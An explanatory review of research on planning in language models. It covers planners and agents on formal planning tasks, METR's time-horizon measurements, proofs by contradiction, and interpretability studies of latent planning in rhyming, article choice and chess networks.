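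A system with tools can pass part of a planning task to another program. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) had a language model translate each task into a formal description, which a conventional planner then solved. Performance varied less across kinds of task than when the model planned directly. It shows that the model could interpret the tasks, but the planner searched for the solutions.

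Tools can also make planning worse. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o on 40 solvable tasks. The model solved 57.5% when it answered directly and 77.5% when it reasoned step by step first, but at most 40.0% as an agent that acted through tools and could inspect the current state at any time.

Having to act should not have put the agents at a disadvantage, because the researchers prove that, with enough steps allowed, an agent can always do at least as well as a planner that uses the same model. It can read the task, make the same plan and carry it out. But the agents in the study checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two-thirds of their attempts ended because they tried something the rules did not allow. The test was strict, since one such action ended the attempt.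 The researchers also deliberately used four older models without reasoning training, because the prompting methods they were testing had been designed for such models.

In 360 attempts at ten impossible tasks, the same systems recognised only 32 times (8.9%) that no plan existed. Recognising impossibility is a different skill from finding a plan. A solver can sometimes find a working plan by guessing, but to show that none exists it has to rule out every route.

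### Tasks that take people a week

Agents based on current models do much longer tasks than any of these. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra puts the 50% time horizon for software tasks at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

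METR published results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that errors in the estimates of human time could make the horizons longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to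 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Results on everyday work are more modest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's own tests, staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

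A week-long task doesn't necessarily require looking a week ahead. A programming agent can run its code after each change, read the error message and try again, so it can correct many mistakes that a Blocksworld solver would have had to foresee. Completing long tasks is good evidence that these systems can keep to a goal, break it into parts and recover from setbacks, but weaker evidence about how far ahead the model looks before it acts.

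### Proofs that begin with a false supposition

Mathematical proofs test both planning and reasoning from counterfactual premises. Finding a proof is much like a planning task. The state is what remains to be proved, the actions are the permitted logical steps, and the goal is to have nothing left to prove. Many proofs also start from a counterfactual premise by assuming the opposite of what they will prove.

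One proof that √2 is not a fraction, for example, starts by supposing that it equals a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even and we can write it as 2c. Substituting gives b² = 2c², so b is even too. But a and b cannot both be even if a/b is in lowest terms, so the supposition was false.

To prove by contradiction that √2 is not a fraction, a model must suppose that it is one, setting aside what it has learned while keeping the rest of arithmetic. This requires contextual override and selective retrieval. A proof checker such as Lean can test the result, because it rejects the proof if a step does not follow or if the conclusion still depends on the supposition. A model that reverted to the usual facts, or treated a supposed statement as proven, would usually produce a proof that fails.

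AI systems can produce checked proofs far beyond this level. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with a search algorithm, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that Lean checked. These proofs refute any general claim that systems built on language models cannot carry out long chains of reasoning, including chains that start from a false premise. They are weaker evidence of what a single model can do alone, because a system like AlphaProof can discard thousands of failed attempts and keep the one that passes.

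Mathematics also removes a difficulty of most counterfactual questions, which is deciding what else would be different. In a proof by contradiction, every axiom and earlier theorem stays in place, and the reasoner can stop as soon as two statements conflict. Someone who asks what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on has no rule for what else to change and no checker to detect errors in the answer.

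## Planning ahead inside the network

When a model reasons in writing, a reader can watch it try one approach, reject it and switch to another. A model may also plan inside its network without writing the plan down, which researchers call latent planning. Much of the evidence comes from rhyming poems, because a line that has to rhyme and still make sense is easier to write if the model chooses the last word early.

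### A carrot and a rabbit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote such lines word by word and chose a rhyming word only at the end.

To check whether Claude plans ahead, researchers broke the network's activity down into features, which are patterns that each respond to roughly one concept, such as rabbits or a particular sound. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

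When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the last word and the words leading up to it. In another poem, Claude had originally followed a line ending in "gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". When the researchers switched on the feature for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. They inserted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, steering the features worked only at the line break.

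The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or Claude may not always plan its rhymes.

### Why decoding a word is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this experiment into a definition. Suppose that a prompt ends at position n. A model is planning for a word t if its activity contains a representation of t that does two things:

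1. It causes the model to write t at a later position, n + k, where k is greater than 1 (forward planning).
2. It causes the model to write earlier words that make t fit (backward planning).

Many earlier studies used a weaker standard. They trained a probe to predict a later word from the network's current activity, and treated success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that always counts up by twos from 0. A probe could predict its output far ahead, even though the model only has to add 2 each time. As in the hidden-grid experiments, a network may also not use what a probe can decode, so researchers have to change the representation and see what happens to the text.

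Even an intervention can be misleading if it tests only the final word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it has processed "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets the first condition but not the second, because the representation didn't affect the words in between. The model would have written "is" whatever the capital was. The carrot couplet meets both conditions.

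### Choosing between "a" and "an"

A model needs to plan only one word ahead to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To write "an", it needs some information about the noun that will follow. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but only the largest did as well with "an". The two smallest always wrote "a".

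Features for the planned noun were active before the models wrote "a" or "an". Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had chosen wrongly, raising them to five times their usual strength greatly improved its choice, while boosting random features did not help. Neither switching the noun features off nor boosting them had much effect where the right answer was "a", perhaps because "a" is so common that a model can write it by default.

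A simple association between the feature for accountants and "an" could produce this result without planning. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen froze the other features so that only the direct effect remained, and it was much weaker. The model could also be treating "an accountant" as a single long word, but a similar explanation is hard to believe for another task in which they found features for the planned word. In "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to choose "is" because the number to come is 1.

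### Rhymes in open models

Planning a whole line is harder, and the evidence from other models is mixed. Given the carrot couplet, the small model Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so it seems to have improvised the rhyme. The model did plan in some programming tasks. To sort pairs by their second item, for instance, it had to write an instruction containing the number 1, since Python counts from 0. When the researchers suppressed an early feature for that 1, the model closed the bracket too soon, left the instruction out, and failed the test. On similar tasks, and sometimes within one task, it switched between planning and improvising.

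Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had the Qwen-3 models write a rhyming second line for each. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, the researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words they wrote after this change set up the new rhyme no better than the original words had. The models seemed to do little planning for most of the second line. Near its end, they retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line and found a word to match. The exceptions were short phrases such as "in the night", which the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes set up by activating "night" early enough.

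Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more generous conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They took lines ending in different rhymes, such as those of "sick" and "pain", and calculated a steering vector from the network's activity at the end of the line:

v = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

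They then added v at a single token at the end of a new "sick" line. Except in the models that rhymed worst, the second line rhymed with "pain" about as often as the model normally produced a rhyme.

To test backward planning, researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. In one case, the model saw "And stood for years, enduring every" with the final word, "trick", removed. If the model had been preparing for the rhyme when it wrote the line, the remaining words should lead to "trick" or a word that rhymes with it more often than chance. This held for all 23 models. When models were steered toward a new rhyme, their lines led to it about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original rhyme. Steering at the end of a question also changed whether models wrote "a" or "an" before the answer, in all 23 models.

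The two studies disagree about whether Qwen-3 models, which both tested, prepare for a rhyme. The average activity that Maar and colleagues altered may represent a subject as well as a sound. Lines that rhyme with "night" are probably about evenings more often than lines that rhyme with "sing", and a second line about an evening makes "night" easy to guess even if the model planned nothing. Hanna and Ameisen avoided this problem by altering only features for sounds, but their search missed some of those features and may have left part of a plan unaltered.

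### Where the plan is held

Changing activity at the end of the first line also makes it hard to tell planning from improvisation, because any method of rhyming has to use the word that the new line must rhyme with. A model that improvised everything would still look back at "sick" when it reached the end of its own line, so altering the activity at "sick" would lead it to produce a different rhyme. A change at the line break that follows is more informative because the line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information found there must have come from earlier in the text.

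In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two places in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, and worked better in larger models. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers ran a model on two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and one in "fear", and copied the activity at one position from the "fear" version into the "fright" version. In one successful case, the model then wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of second lines that took the copied rhyme when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer.

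| Model | Activity replaced at the rhyme word | Activity replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. In the other 13 models, the figure at the line break was 7% or less, even where a probe could read the rhyme. About halfway through Gemma's 62 layers, the influence on the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break, and five attention heads carried most of it. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B.

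This is strong evidence against treating a decodable rhyme as a plan, though it comes from five pairs of prompts and one kind of task. The other 13 models may still plan. The rhyme word remains available to them, so they don't need to store a copy at the line break, and Ma and Rui did not test whether the models prepared for the ending partway through the line.

### One word in view, or several options compared

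Writing towards "rabbit" only requires finding words that reach one goal, whereas a driver choosing between routes has to compare several options. Claude also had a second candidate word active, and used it when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". But the experiment doesn't show that Claude worked out a line for each word and chose the better one, because "rabbit" may simply have been the stronger association.

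Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for signs that a network retains information about more than one solution. They trained small transformers to find paths through graphs that each contained two correct paths and a decoy. For problems the network solved, they measured how much information its activity before answering carried about the correct path it did not use, and divided this by how much it carried about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the network retained something about the alternative. With ordinary next-token training, the ratio was 7.60 for paths of four points and 1.45 for paths of six.

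These networks had information about a path they did not take, but the researchers did not intervene to test whether it affected the choice. A network could also acquire this information without comparing the paths, by searching back from the goal and finding both correct ones. On the star graphs, where only one path reaches the goal, Xu and colleagues consider backward tracing the most efficient method, and it never requires following several branches at once.

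In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for a rejected option in a much larger model, Gemma 4 31B. The model read the rules of a small graph and chose between two branches that led to different rewards. In an early version, a probe correctly named a point on the unchosen branch in both of two related graphs 69% of the time. Each branch had only one point at that depth, so the probe could have identified the chosen point and named the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 82%.

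Sion then built pairs of graphs in which the chosen branch stayed the same but two points on the other branch swapped roles, so that the one that had led to a reward now led to a dead end, and vice versa. In the condition that best excluded shortcuts, the probe identified the point leading to the reward 52.1% of the time, which was not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. It identified the continuation of the chosen branch 75.6% of the time. However, the two tests were not closely matched, and accuracy on the unchosen branch rose to 70.3% when the prompt gave the rules in a different order. The model may therefore represent the branch it rejects, but in a form that this probe could not always read.

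The best causal evidence of a network weighing options comes from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines a neural network with a search algorithm, but the network can also choose moves by itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the network represents good future moves and that these representations affect its choice in some positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) then studied puzzles with two promising lines of play, to which the network gave roughly equal chances. Disrupting the network's information about the player's second move in one line often made it more likely to begin the other line.

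What would happen later on one line therefore affected the choice between the two, much as it should in a comparison. Lowering one move's probability automatically raises the others, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but a program that calculates each move's value and picks the highest also needs nothing more than this. Cruz cautions that the results can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Look-ahead is also unusually useful in chess, so a network trained on the game is more likely to learn it. The same is true of Sokoban, where *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning (2025)* used probes to decode an agent's plans for moving the boxes.

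Some experimental language models can search more because they take many unwritten steps before answering. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied one such model answering multiple-choice questions. It spread its probability over several answers, then settled on one, and in 32% of cases it later switched to another answer, usually for the better. When the researchers made the wrong answers implausible, it spent 54% less time exploring. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) found that a model trained to reason in this way on school mathematics typically spread its evidence over three or four lines of reasoning. Both models considered alternative answers or calculations rather than actions with different consequences.

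When language models write out a chain of thought, they can visibly work out where several actions would lead and choose among them, but none of these experiments shows an ordinary language model doing this without writing anything down.

### Planning a rhyme and failing a what-if question

A model that plans the rhyme "rabbit" in advance can still answer that the Eiffel Tower would be in France if Paris were in Italy. Planning the rhyme uses only stored knowledge about how words sound and what rabbits eat, and no premise contradicts that knowledge. Practice at rhyming doesn't teach a model to put a premise ahead of stored knowledge (contextual override), which the Eiffel Tower question requires, or to infer unstated facts from evidence (abduction), which the question about the field with 3 sacks of fertiliser requires.

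Models also don't seem to have a single planning mechanism for everything. Maar and colleagues altered two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B and reproduced 59 to 93% of the effect of steering a rhyme, but those heads contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen describe such planning abilities as piecemeal. They suggest that a model first learns to plan where planning most reduces its training errors, so a small model may learn to plan when choosing between "a" and "an", which are very common in English, but not when writing couplets.

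Llama 3.1 8B is one of the models in which Maar and colleagues found signs of planning, yet it was less accurate on the Wikipedia articles with invented facts. A wrong answer to a counterfactual question therefore doesn't prove that a model never plans, but it may be evidence that the model would plan badly when a task requires the same skill, such as working out the effects of an unfamiliar rule.

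A model can also work out a consequence but fail to use it when planning. The Qwen-3 models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog was left, but tended to write "there are 1 dog". Hanna and Ameisen think teacher forcing may be partly responsible, because a model that wrongly predicts "are" in training still receives the correct "is" before it has to predict the number. They expect more pressure to plan when a model trains on its own text.
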